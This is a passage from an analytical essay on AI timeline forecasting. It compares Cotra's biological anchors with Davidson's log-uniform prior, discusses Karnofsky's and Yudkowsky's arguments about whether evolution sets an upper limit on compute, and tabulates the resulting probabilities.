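The gap between the evolution model and the log-uniform prior has a different cause, the extra *a* in the denominator. In the trial framework, each failure is evidence that the problem is harder, so the chance of success in the next order of magnitude, given failure so far, falls from 4.8% for the first order above 10^21 to 2.5% for the last one below 10^41. The log-uniform prior confines the probability to a fixed range, so each failure concentrates it in the remaining orders, and the same chance rises from 4% to 17% over those orders.

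This only works if the range has an end-point. Davidson warns that his trial framework handles end-points badly, and he recommends the log-uniform prior to anyone who thinks AGI is very likely by the time compute reaches the evolution anchor. The forecast depends heavily on how likely. His evolution model gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP, while his log-uniform prior gives 80%. If we reduce the log-uniform prior to 50% as well, each order of magnitude gets 2.5%, and the figures for 2036 drop from 15% and 29% to about 9% and 17%. The supposed ignorance prior then gives AGI by 2036 a lower probability than the evolution model does in both cases.

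The lower limit of the log-uniform prior hardly matters. Starting the prior at GPT-3's compute, and ignoring the two weeks of brain activity, moves the conservative figure from 14.8% to 15.1%. Davidson's log-uniform forecast depends almost entirely on the upper limit of 10^41 and the 80% probability assigned below it, and both are claims about evolution.

An even spread below the limit is also open to dispute. Even if replaying evolution would certainly produce AGI at 10^41 FLOP, it doesn't follow that a replay with 10^26 FLOP has a decent chance. A search with a few dozen simulated creatures is hopeless, so one might prefer to concentrate the evolutionary route's probability near 10^41 and let other hypotheses account for the rest. The usual answer is that the prior covers whichever discoverable method needs the least compute, not evolutionary search in particular, and that if all we know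 about this method is that it needs less than 10^41 FLOP, an even spread over the logarithm is a reasonable first guess. I think that's a fair answer for someone who knows nothing else, but few forecasters are in that position.

Davidson gives the four compute models equal weight and gets 15% when he averages over both budgets. He leaves the log-uniform prior out of his final calculation, which combines the other three compute models with models based on years and researchers and reserves 10% for AGI being impossible. His central estimate is 8% by 2036. Epoch AI lists as a limitation that the framework ignores how far existing systems are from AGI. In 2021, this was a reason to think its near-term probabilities were too high.

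### The same prior beside a bell curve

A forecaster who uses anchors sets a range and also claims that some orders of magnitude within it are more probable than others. To see how much that claim matters, we can use a normal distribution over log10 FLOP, centred on 10^33 FLOP with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. This is a simplified example with round numbers, not Cotra's distribution.

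The table cuts off both distributions below GPT-3's compute. The two smaller advances are Davidson's. The two larger ones are what sixteen years of growth in effective compute would produce at 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten gives the first rate as the growth Cotra expected and the second as the growth that followed.

| Advance by 2036, orders of magnitude | Measure of compute | Log-uniform prior | Toy bell curve |
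|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Physical, $100 million run | 15% | 2% |
| 6.3 | Physical, $100 billion run | 28% | 14% |
| 8.9 | Effective, 3.6-fold a year | 40% | 42% |
| 16.5 | Effective, 10.7-fold a year | 73% | 99% |

(Starting at Davidson's 2.7 orders instead of 2.5 raises some of these by up to three points.)

In the conservative case, the log-uniform distribution gives a near-term probability seven or eight times the bell curve's. Yet the two distributions differ very little in relative entropy. Over the same twenty orders of magnitude, the bell curve is only 0.7 bits more concentrated than an even spread. The 20% that Davidson sets aside brings the difference to about one bit. Without that reserve, the difference is 0.7 bits and the log-uniform probability rises to 19%, ten times the bell curve's.

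Relative entropy averages over the whole distribution, while the chance of AGI within a few years depends on one edge of it. The bell curve puts almost no probability at that edge, and the log-uniform prior puts as much there as anywhere else. So the anchors can make a difference to someone planning for the next decade even if they narrow the range by less than one bit.

The log-uniform prior favors short timelines more than the anchored forecast does in the first row of the table, but this reverses further out. The curves have crossed by 8.9 orders of magnitude. At 16.5, the anchored bell curve leaves almost no chance of a longer wait, while the log-uniform prior still leaves more than a one in four chance.

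The table's four rows also don't all measure the same thing. Davidson counts physical compute, the FLOP that a training run performs, while Cotra states her requirement for 2020 algorithms and so must count effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. If the log-uniform prior is also about 2020 algorithms, Davidson's 15% and 29% are too low because they leave out that progress. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the prior's probability rises by 2.5 percentage points a year, and if it grows 10.7-fold, by 4.6. The prior reaches 50% in about 2040 at the slower rate and about 2031 at the faster one, a nine-year gap due entirely to the growth rate. At either rate, the toy bell curve reaches 50% only two or three years before the log-uniform prior.

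### Cotra's own percentiles

Cotra's distribution is much wider than the toy distribution. We can compare it with the log-uniform prior by applying her trends to both. By her figures, a developer could spend $8 billion on one run in 2031 and about $45 billion in 2036. I assume algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every three years. The row for 2052 is rougher because by then spending has reached its ceiling of around half a trillion dollars and algorithmic progress is near the limit she sets.

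| Year | Affordable effective compute | Log-uniform prior | Toy bell curve | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| 2036 | 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP | 34% | 27% | about 15% |
| 2052 | 10^35 to 10^36 FLOP | 51–56% | 75–84% | 50% |

A log-uniform prior up to 10^41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability left over, gives nearly the same median year as the report. The critics are therefore right about the median, which is the number people quoted most.

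Cotra gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, while the log-uniform prior gives 26%. By 2036, her probability is still less than half the prior's. The anchors lower her near-term probabilities, though one might expect the opposite from a report that people read as a warning.

A bell curve drawn through Cotra's 10% and 50% points has a standard deviation of between four and five orders of magnitude. It carries less than half a bit more information than Davidson's log-uniform prior. This reconstruction is crude because her actual distribution is a lumpy mixture, but like her own weights, it leaves roughly a tenth of the probability beyond 10^41 FLOP. So the real anchored forecast is even closer to the flat prior than the toy model is, yet it still cuts the probability for 2031 by more than half.

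Whether that cut reflects knowledge depends on where the weights came from.

### Who chose the weights

Cotra chose the weights of 5, 20, 10, 30, 15 and 10% without deriving them from a formula or dataset. Her report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two AI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, but she presents the conclusions as hers alone.

Cotra gives reasons for her weights. She treats the long-horizon network as a "naive default", which assumes a model about ten times the size of the brain, today's kind of architecture and learning methods, and no shortcut for training skills that take months to play out. For each hypothesis that requires less compute, at least one of these assumptions must be false, and she asks how plausible that is. She thinks some mixture of human feedback, breaking tasks into pieces and skills carrying over from short tasks to long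 ones could well shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude, so she gives the medium horizon the most weight. Shortening it by five or six orders seems harder. But several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, and she gives the short horizon 20%.

She has something close to a test of the genome anchor. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If the genome determines how much compute it takes to learn to learn, then training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does should have cost about $2.25 million in 2020. Researchers had tried various ways to build such models, without success. She calls this substantial evidence against the anchor but still gives the anchor a 10% weight.

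The lifetime anchor gets 5%. She cites "almost a factor of ~2 update" from the fact that no company had already built transformative AI cheaply. By her own account, that argument removed about 30% of the anchor's distribution, which is a factor of 1.4. The slip matters little, though it shows how loosely the evidence constrains these numbers.

Some weights affect the forecast far more than others. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects criticisms of the evolution anchor, including Marius Hobbhahn's view that its weight should fall from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Spreading those seven points over the anchors that require less compute would raise Cotra's 10% probability for 2031 to only about 11%, since the evolution anchor adds almost no probability that early.

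She gives 80% to the long-horizon network or something that needs less compute. She says she could understand someone choosing a figure closer to one third, which would cut her 10% for 2031 to about 4%. The lifetime anchor also has a lot of influence for its 5% weight. Its median requirement is 10^28 FLOP, well below what she thinks a developer could afford in 2031, so more than half of that weight counts toward the 2031 forecast and makes up at least a quarter of the 10%.

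### An ignorance prior inside the anchors

Cotra uses a log-uniform prior within each of the three horizon bands for the neural-network anchor, spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of the horizon.

The three bands cover nine orders of magnitude and carry 65% of the weight. An even split would give each band 21.7%, but she gives them 20%, 30% and 15%. Her preference for the middle band amounts to 0.06 bits of information relative to the even split.

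One of Cotra's illustrations shows why she couldn't do much better. She supposes that training has to cover skills on many timescales, with a fixed fraction of the data going to the shortest, the same fraction of what remains going to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that fraction is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. Nobody knew which was closer to the truth, and the two horizons differ by about five orders of magnitude in the training compute they require.

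Most of the anchored forecast's weight is spread almost log-uniformly over nine orders of magnitude, with the edges blurred by uncertainty about model size. Biology determines where that range sits. Brain speed and the scaling of neural networks put training compute at about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon, so the range runs from roughly 10^30 to 10^39 FLOP. Davidson's log-uniform prior runs from 10^23.5 to 10^41 FLOP after excluding the amounts that had failed by 2020. The two forecasts disagree mainly about the six or seven orders of magnitude just above GPT-3. The log-uniform prior gives these the same weight per order as the rest of its range, while Cotra's assumption of brain-sized networks mostly rules them out.

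This is an empirical claim that a model much smaller than a brain, trained mostly on short tasks, probably won't be transformative. It may be false, but it could not have come from an ignorance prior alone.

### Do the extremes cancel?

In his retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that "the highest and lowest anchors cancel out," leaving the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, near the average. He adds that keeping only that anchor would barely change the model's estimates.

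He's right about the median, because the weight is split equally on either side of the medium-horizon network. The anchors that need less compute have 5 + 20 + 10 = 35% of the weight. Those that need more, together with the possibility that none suffices, have 15 + 10 + 10 = 35%. The median therefore has to land somewhere near the medium-horizon anchor, and replacing 10^41 with a number a million times larger would hardly shift it.

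But the balance comes from Cotra's judgement, and nothing in neuroscience or evolutionary history makes the two sides equal. If a forecaster put 20% on the lifetime anchor and nothing beyond the evolution anchor, the extremes would no longer cancel out.

The claim also fails for everything except the median, because throwing out the extremes leaves the central date unchanged but removes most of the probability of a much earlier or later one. The medium-horizon anchor is centred on 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude above what Cotra thinks a developer could afford in 2031. If it has a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude (my guess at the width of her curve), on its own it gives a probability of about 2% by 2031, a fifth of her figure. It also gives about a 0.5% chance that the requirement exceeds 10^41 FLOP, whereas she reserves 10% for the failure of all the anchors.

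Some critics reply more harshly by imagining a government economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% next year. The pessimistic end of her forecast rests on the Second Coming, which ends all economic activity, and the optimistic end rests on aliens sharing their technology. She gives each event a 10% chance and explains that they cancel out. The critics argue that this wouldn't reassure a prime minister, because those probabilities show that her forecasting method is broken, and the same method produced her sensible-looking central forecast.

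The nematodes in Cotra's report correspond to the aliens. The critics argue that computation inside worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, so a total that comes almost entirely from worms should have been a warning about the method.

I think the analogy is about half right. It shows that the method can't be defended by saying that the anchors' errors cancel. Averaging improves an estimate when several people measure the same thing and make independent mistakes, but Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, at most one of which is correct, and averaging wrong hypotheses doesn't produce a right one.

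The nematodes are a weaker example than they seem. Cotra estimated that all the nematodes alive today perform about 10^25 FLOP per second, and that today's humans perform nearly as much, about 7 × 10^24. Because humans were few for most of history and tiny animals were plentiful, she used a nematode to represent the average ancestor. She did not find that nematodes had done nearly all of evolution's computing. Her method is crude, but only a much better count could move the total by more than a few orders of magnitude, and she gives the result a tenth of the weight.

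An error in the worm count doesn't affect the middle anchors, which don't use it. It is also reasonable for a forecast to put some probability on enormous compute requirements, because plenty of AI researchers in 2020 thought that no affordable amount of compute would be enough.

It is more worrying that five of the six anchors use Cotra's estimate of the brain's speed. An error there moves all five in the same direction, so no choice of weights among them would cancel it. The effect nearly doubles for the three neural-network anchors, because a faster brain implies a bigger model, which needs more data. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Cotra estimates, those three anchors each rise by about 1.8 orders of magnitude, which delays their dates by roughly five years if spending has not yet reached its ceiling.

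## Whether biology sets a usable upper limit

Davidson's log-uniform forecast depends almost entirely on where its range ends, and he took that endpoint from the evolution anchor. Many defenders of the anchors think their best use is to set an upper limit like this. They say biology can show that the compute requirement isn't astronomically large, even if it can't identify the year, but Yudkowsky denies that biology can set even that limit.

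### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* begins by conceding most of the usual criticisms. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI the way Cotra's model assumes, by blind trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and become less narrow, until some combination of them automates enough research to be transformative. This path wouldn't require a single giant training run. He also accepts that compute probably isn't the only obstacle. A climate model's output is a real estimate of the temperature because the model includes a best guess for every major influence, whereas Cotra's model leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter.

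He still thinks her work limits what a reasonable person can believe.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | Enough compute could be affordable, but several uncertain things would have to go right |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | Developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks |
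| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% | Developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history performed |

Researchers would also have a long time to solve any problems that compute alone does not solve. The essay came forty years after the Apple IIe, and eighty years is longer than programmable computers had existed when it was written.

Karnofsky says he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60 to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he puts the burden of proof on anyone predicting something so extraordinary. That makes 2060 a median rather than an upper limit. The actual bounds, given in the third column, are loose.

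We can test how loose Karnofsky's ranges are by checking whether Davidson's log-uniform prior fits them. With Cotra's trends and an upper limit of 10^41 FLOP, the prior gives a probability of about 34% by 2036, between 55% and 60% by 2060, and 78% by 2100. This assumes that a developer can afford 10^36 to 10^37 effective FLOP in 2060 and 10^41 in 2100. All three figures are well inside Karnofsky's ranges. If the upper limit rises to 10^60 FLOP, they drop to 17%, about 28% and 38%, which still just fit. With a limit of 10^80, the prior no longer fits, because it gives only about 18% by 2060 and 25% by 2100.

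So Karnofsky's bounds exclude the view that the compute requirement could be almost anything, but they don't favor Cotra's forecast over a flat prior that ends at the evolution anchor. He would probably accept this. His *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) describes the framework as a way to move people away from the common intuition that AI is far off and can be ignored. He adds that people who expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology will find no argument in it for changing their minds.

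### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's objection is that the resource "gets consumed differently". In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character from about 2006 has added up the computation of every brain before modern humans, got 10^43 operations, and concluded that AGI isn't coming soon. (Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure. Cotra's is 10^41, but most of the later argument uses 10^43.)

Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody thinks AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That comparison is obviously silly because we know how bodies turn food into nerve impulses and how chips use electricity, and the two processes have little in common. We know much less about how brains use computation, and nothing about how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky argues that if we did know, we would find differences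 just as large, so our ignorance shouldn't make comparing their computation seem more credible.

He thinks a forecaster needs to know how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Biology supplies a single data point about the third, from a process that worked nothing like research. He writes that the evolution figure is "just not a relevant fact."

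Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if power had the same record as computation and no better measure were available. For power to have that record, AI would need to have improved steadily as it used more power, seemed roughly insect-like when it used roughly as much power as an insect, and first come within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use as vision and speech recognition began to work.

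This is a good reason to prefer operations to watts. However, Karnofsky's evidence is about the computation needed to run a system of a given ability, so it supports the anchors based on brain size. It is not relevant to the evolution anchor, which is an estimate of the computation needed to search for a mind.

He needs a weaker claim to use the evolution figure as a limit, that people can use computation "at least as intelligently as evolution did". One reader objected that research and evolution follow different paths through the space of possible designs, so the length of one path doesn't indicate the length of the other. A defender of the anchors answered that this difference doesn't refute the guess that research will need no more computation than evolution did. I think the defender is right that the burden falls on those who reject the limit to explain why researchers, who can copy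 evolution's successful designs and skip its failures, might still need more computation.

### The concession

Yudkowsky originally complained that Cotra's estimate was uninformative and that it was predictably too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less compute. In his dialogue, the character who represents Open Philanthropy (Yudkowsky wrote both sides) asks how both complaints can be true. If the estimate is predictably too high, the true requirement lies below it, so the estimate is a soft upper bound and therefore informative.

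Yudkowsky first answers that the bound assumes Cotra's imagined system would work at all. He suspects that if someone scaled up the exact design of GPT-3 to the size of a brain, it would stop improving at about the level one would expect from GPT-4. In that case, no amount of compute spent on that design would produce AGI, and her figure would not be a limit on anything. (Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, though partly through training methods that GPT-3 lacked.)

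The character then argues that if the design might not work, the estimate could as easily be too low as too high, so Yudkowsky has to choose. He admits "there's some justice to that" and revises his position to say that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he concludes from his own model of AI progress that Cotra's dates are too late.

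The revised position is consistent, since someone can think a stopped clock is useless and still know from the sun that it is slow. But the claim that Cotra's dates are too late now rests entirely on Yudkowsky's own model, which he never set out in numbers. Astral Codex Ten could find little more than the even odds on 2030 that he offered, half seriously, to the economist Bryan Caplan.

Yudkowsky had called the assumption that the design would work tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky calls a slightly modified version of it tentative and probably true. Karnofsky doesn't expect the exact GPT design to be enough, but he thinks something fairly close to it would be a strong contender, given enough compute and a few more decades of ideas. This disagreement is about neural networks, and experiments could settle it. The evolution anchor doesn't have the same weakness, because evolution did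 produce general intelligence at least once.

For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky suggests treating the compute estimates for evolution and for a single brain as two ends of a scale. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer and almost no understanding of minds might have had to run an evolutionary tournament of 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections, then reduced the compute needed by the most efficient known approach by about ten orders of magnitude, bringing it closer to the estimate for one brain. Further discoveries will reduce it further. He considers this a clever argument for people who are going to make the mistake of relying on biology anyway, and he doesn't think it provides useful dates.

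A fixed log-uniform prior doesn't account for the fact that the compute requirement falls as knowledge grows. Cotra models this as a steady halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky thinks her rate can't be right, because by his reckoning it implies only a fiftyfold gain between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using 2006 methods with fifty times the compute could then have matched any result of 2021, which he finds absurd. If progress comes in jumps larger than her rate allows, an upper limit calculated for one year's algorithms remains valid but soon becomes far too high, and so less useful.

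### Are even odds at 10^33 a fair guess?

In the comments beneath Karnofsky's reply, readers argued about whether the evolution figure affects a forecast at all. A sceptic asked what important claim it could support. One reader suggested imagining a person who thinks AI could be one year away or a thousand. If she learns that in a particular year $1,000 will buy as much computation as all of evolution used, the reader argued, she should surely think it less likely that AI will arrive centuries after that year.

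The sceptic replied that this upper limit gives readers no new information. The limit of 10^43 operations is about what a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer powered by the whole output of a star, would perform in a year. Few readers of AI forecasts doubt that AI will arrive before such a computer.

Another reader thought it was a mistake to dismiss a limit just because no one will reach it. Suppose every government bans training runs more than ten times as large as today's biggest, and then someone proves that a run a hundred times as large as today's biggest would produce AGI. The ban would still prevent that run, but the proof should make us expect AGI sooner, because if a hundredfold increase is enough, a tenfold increase might be too, perhaps after another decade of research.

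The sceptic accepted this for small factors. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster, but they almost never gain a factor of 10^10 without switching to a different kind of algorithm. The number of operations the old method needed is then irrelevant, so knowing that brute-force evolution takes 10^43 operations rather than 10^70 would not help predict whether a cleverer method takes 10^30.

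So the sceptic proposed a test. If Cotra had concluded that evolution took 10^60 operations, what would change?

A defender answered that doubling the range would halve the probability of each order of magnitude. If twenty orders of magnitude separate present compute from the limit, each gets about 5%, and if forty do, each gets about 2.5%. (The gap from 10^23 to 10^60 is 37 orders, which makes it 2.7%.) The chance of success in the next four orders of magnitude therefore falls from 20% to 10%.

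The sceptic asked whether the defender would apply this reasoning to any algorithm. If a known method takes Y operations, is there really a 50% chance that a related one takes only the square root of Y? The defender more or less said yes. If we know only that 10^43 FLOP is enough and 10^23 is not, a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough is a reasonable first guess. The same goes for any unknown number between two such limits, including the mass of a random object in the universe.

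The defender made an exception for much larger numbers. If 2^(2^100) operations were enough and 2^(2^10) were not, the defender would put the median nearer 2^(2^50) than 2^(2^99), the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. For numbers that size, the defender would spread probability evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. Choosing a scale is an old problem for ignorance priors. The defender chose by judgement, and the choice seems sensible, but the two limits don't determine it.

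The sceptic knew of no reason to think that the number of steps algorithms take is distributed this way, and could easily think of simple counterexamples, such as sorting. A naive method takes about 10^12 steps to sort a million items, and reading them takes 10^6, so the defender's rule gives 10^9. Good methods need about 2 × 10^7, so the guess is about 50 times too high, though much closer than 10^12. The defender said that reductions on the scale of 10^40 to 10^30 are routine, and that a slow algorithm is often a sign that a problem can be solved at all.

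The sceptic also objected that a limit derived from evolution need not apply to neural networks, whose performance might level off before they reach AGI, however large developers make them. This is true, but the limit applies to whichever method needs the least compute, which will be something else if neural networks fail. The limit gives no reason to expect success at any particular point below it, so the 20% chance for the next four orders of magnitude comes from the even spread as well as from biology.

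The evolution figure is most useful as an upper limit for people who know little else about AI. Reducing the range from forty orders of magnitude to twenty gains one bit of information, which doubles the near-term probability for someone who has only a log-uniform prior. A forecaster who already has a view about neural networks gains much less. Only about 0.04% of the toy bell curve centred on 10^33 FLOP lies above 10^43, so raising the limit from 10^43 to 10^60 changes almost nothing.

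The defender made a similar point from the other direction, noting that Cotra's estimates from machine learning already cover much of the range up to 10^40. If evolution had needed vastly more than that, we would have more reason to suspect that those estimates are too low. That doubt would affect the anchored forecast more than a change in where its tail ends, but nobody in the discussion estimated how much more.

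### Corrections to 10^41

Cotra's total leaves out the environment in which animals competed, which anyone who reruns evolution on a computer has to simulate as well.

She thinks the environment will probably take less compute than the model. Supplying text, images and video to a model takes almost no compute. Video games take about as much compute to run as the AI systems that play them, and those systems could still get larger. She is less confident about rich simulated worlds with realistic physics.

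One defender worked out how much computation an environment could use without affecting her total. The nervous systems in her estimate perform 10^25 FLOP per second, so another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would be a rounding error. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is nearly 10^12 FLOP per second for each 10-metre by 10-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card provides. That sounds like enough for decent physics, although critics pointed out that animals and objects would have to move between squares.

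The compute estimate rises if every creature needs detailed surroundings. Cotra's 10^21 worms would get only about 4,000 FLOP per second each. Giving each worm 10^11 FLOP per second, about a tenth of a graphics card's speed, would raise the total to around 10^48 FLOP. The same defender thought the worms hardly mattered and that a programmer might cut the compute needed by six orders of magnitude by running evolution more efficiently than nature did.

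Two estimates that start from energy use instead of a count of animals come to 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, both within a factor of five of Cotra's figure. That is surprisingly close for a quantity this hard to measure, but the estimates cover only what nervous systems did, so their agreement is not evidence about how much compute anything else would add.

In a review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin raised the deeper problem that a programmer rerunning evolution has to specify the space of designs to search, and Cotra doesn't say what that space is. Natural selection searched among genomes, which chemistry turned into working bodies and brains. A programmer who chose a space with no minds in it, or one where small changes never led to small improvements, could use 10^41 FLOP or 10^60 and still fail. Finding a good space might take a major scientific discovery. That gives Karnofsky's critics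 the reason they needed for why researchers could do worse than evolution despite being cleverer.

The table shows how each correction changes the log-uniform prior. Every row uses Cotra's trends and excludes the amounts of compute that had proved insufficient by the time of GPT-3. All but the last keep Davidson's 20% probability for requirements above the limit.

| Change | Upper limit, FLOP | Probability by 2036 | Median requirement, FLOP |
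|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 34% | 6 × 10^34 |
| Higher energy-based estimate | 6 × 10^40 | 35% | 4 × 10^34 |
| Lower energy-based estimate | 2 × 10^40 | 35% | 2 × 10^34 |
| Six orders of magnitude saved by efficient search | 10^35 | 51% | 10^31 |
| Detailed surroundings for every worm | 10^48 | 25% | 10^39 |
| The sceptic's test | 10^60 | 17% | 4 × 10^46 |
| Chance that the limit holds cut from 80% to 50% | 10^41 | 20% | Above 10^41 |

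The energy-based estimates make no practical difference. The environment could matter, but even seven extra orders of magnitude of compute reduce the probability for 2036 by only about a quarter. Lin's objection is more damaging because it affects whether the limit holds at all. If it lowers the probability that the limit holds from 80% to 50%, the near-term forecast falls by more than it would from including all the compute for the worms' environment.

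Cotra's own forecast is much less sensitive. She gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and about an even chance of being affordable by 2100, so it contributes about five percentage points to her probability for the century. Raising the anchor to 10^48 would lower that probability by about four points and her probability for 2036 by less than half a point. She had also allowed for such errors by giving the anchor a wide spread.

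Nobody can estimate the size of one correction to the upper limit. We can only ask about evolution on a planet where it produced intelligent life, so our own history may have been unusually quick. If only one in a thousand planets like ours ever produced intelligent life, a programmer might need to rerun evolution about a thousand times, which would add three orders of magnitude to the compute required. If the fraction were one in 10^20, the limit would be too high to be useful.

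All of these are limits on compute, and they constrain dates only if compute is what developers lack. In a comment on Karnofsky's reply, a researcher who had built language benchmarks argued that data could be just as serious an obstacle. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and an enormous supply of text was available for that. Nobody knew what data would teach a model to do science, or how to tell whether existing text contained enough of it. The only safe upper limit on data the researcher could suggest was the complete history of the Earth since life began.

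Another reader thought money would solve this. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to pay 2,000 trained people $100,000 a year for five years to build training environments. The researcher replied that we only know how to buy the easy kind of data. A defender of Cotra's estimates mostly agreed with the researcher and considered this a better objection than Yudkowsky's, but still thought several decades was a long time to find a solution.

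### Does a lifetime of brain activity exclude anything?

The lifetime anchor is not a matching lower limit, although people often treat it as one. A child who grows into a competent adult shows that 10^24 FLOP is enough for a learner that starts with an infant's brain, and evolution shows that 10^41 FLOP is enough for a process that starts with no design. Both examples show that an amount was sufficient, which doesn't rule out succeeding with less compute.

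Yudkowsky is confident that a mind could run on less compute than a human brain uses. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Most neurons fire well under 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip could do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can always simulate a slow parallel one with the same total number of operations, but the reverse isn't generally true. Neurons are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes them a lot of computation.

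He also argues that brains use about half a million times more energy than physics requires, and takes this as a sign that biology is inefficient in general. This is his weakest argument. One reader disputed the figure, and another pointed out that energy and computation are different things, since neurons save energy by being slow. Karnofsky wouldn't bet on the first AGI having software more than a hundred times as efficient as the brain's, but he was talking about the coming decades, not what is possible in principle.

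The lifetime figure is no better as an upper limit for the systems people build. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a newborn's brain, while a neural network usually starts from random numbers. The defender who took the data objection seriously expected that a network would need extensive training before it could learn as quickly as a person. Cotra's thousandfold increase to the lifetime anchor is meant to account for this difference.

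A brain-based upper limit has already failed once, at least on paper. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. They matched it in 2008. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character named Humbali defends the estimate by adding six orders of magnitude on either side. He says AGI is unlikely while the best computers manage only 10^7 operations per second, but that its absence would be surprising once they reach 10^19. Yudkowsky notes that ten of Google's largest chip clusters could supply 10^19 in 2021, when there was still no AGI. He adds that it wouldn't be very impressive for such a wide range to contain the answer.

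Experience with systems such as AlphaStar and GPT-3 is what rules out low compute requirements. The results apply only to the methods their developers tried, so they don't prove that a better method would have needed more compute than these systems used. But they are direct evidence about AI, and when Cotra wrote, the compute used to train such systems was already within a factor of about three of the lifetime figure. A log-uniform prior therefore loses almost nothing by ignoring biology at the lower end.

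## Which outcomes the framework rules out

Critics also say that no arrival date could count against Cotra's framework. The philosopher Karl Popper made this kind of complaint famous in the 1930s by arguing that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Every probabilistic forecast has trouble meeting that standard. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by 2031 can reply that unlikely things happen. Popper knew about the problem and proposed that scientists agree in advance to treat a sufficiently improbable result as a refutation.

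Forecasters usually keep score instead. The logarithmic score is

S = log2 p

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. She scores 0 if she was certain of it, −1 if she gave it even odds, and minus infinity if she called it impossible, which is the case Popper had in mind. She can expect her best score by reporting what she really believes, so it doesn't pay to be vaguer or bolder than that.

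The gap between two forecasters' scores shows how far a result should shift our trust from one to the other. Cotra gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, and the log-uniform prior that ends at the evolution anchor gives 26%. If it arrives by then, the prior scores 1.4 bits higher, and someone who had trusted both equally should favour the prior by 72 to 28. If it doesn't, Cotra scores 0.3 bits higher, and that person should favour her by 55 to 45. Small differences like these add up over thousands of daily weather forecasts, but transformative AI arrives only once.

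### From compute to calendar years

Effective compute would take about 31 years to grow by the seventeen orders of magnitude between the raw lifetime and evolution figures if it grew 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra expected, and about 17 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate since 2020.

The table applies both rates to the median requirement of each anchor, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The last column uses Cotra's trends, including her limits on them.

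| Anchor | Median requirement, FLOP | 10.7-fold a year | 3.6-fold a year | Cotra's trends with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2024 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2027 | 2034 | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2030 | 2038 | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2031 | 2040 | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2034 | 2046 | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2037 | 2052 | 2078 or later |

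The limits hardly matter until the 2040s. Around 2042, spending reaches its ceiling, and annual growth in the physical compute a developer can afford drops from about 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. Algorithmic progress also stops, after two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and up to five for the evolution anchor. Cotra also caps the compute a dollar can buy at 10^24 FLOP, which her trend reaches in about 2078. After that, affordable compute grows only as fast as the economy. At 3% a year, a tenfold increase takes 78 years.

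The compute required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable in the late 2070s if each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit. If the trends slow as they approach their limits, the date moves towards 2100.

The dates in the lower rows of the 10.7-fold growth column are probably too early, because that rate is unlikely to last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, and that electric power is likely to be the first constraint. If algorithms improve threefold a year in the decade to 2030, that run is worth about 10^34 effective FLOP, close to the medium-horizon anchor. But *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the six years of scaling after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. The last seven orders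 of magnitude before the evolution anchor would then take about eleven years instead of seven, even if algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

### Likely and unlikely dates

| Transformative AI arrives | Cotra, 2020 | Log-uniform prior | Cotra's score minus the prior's, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
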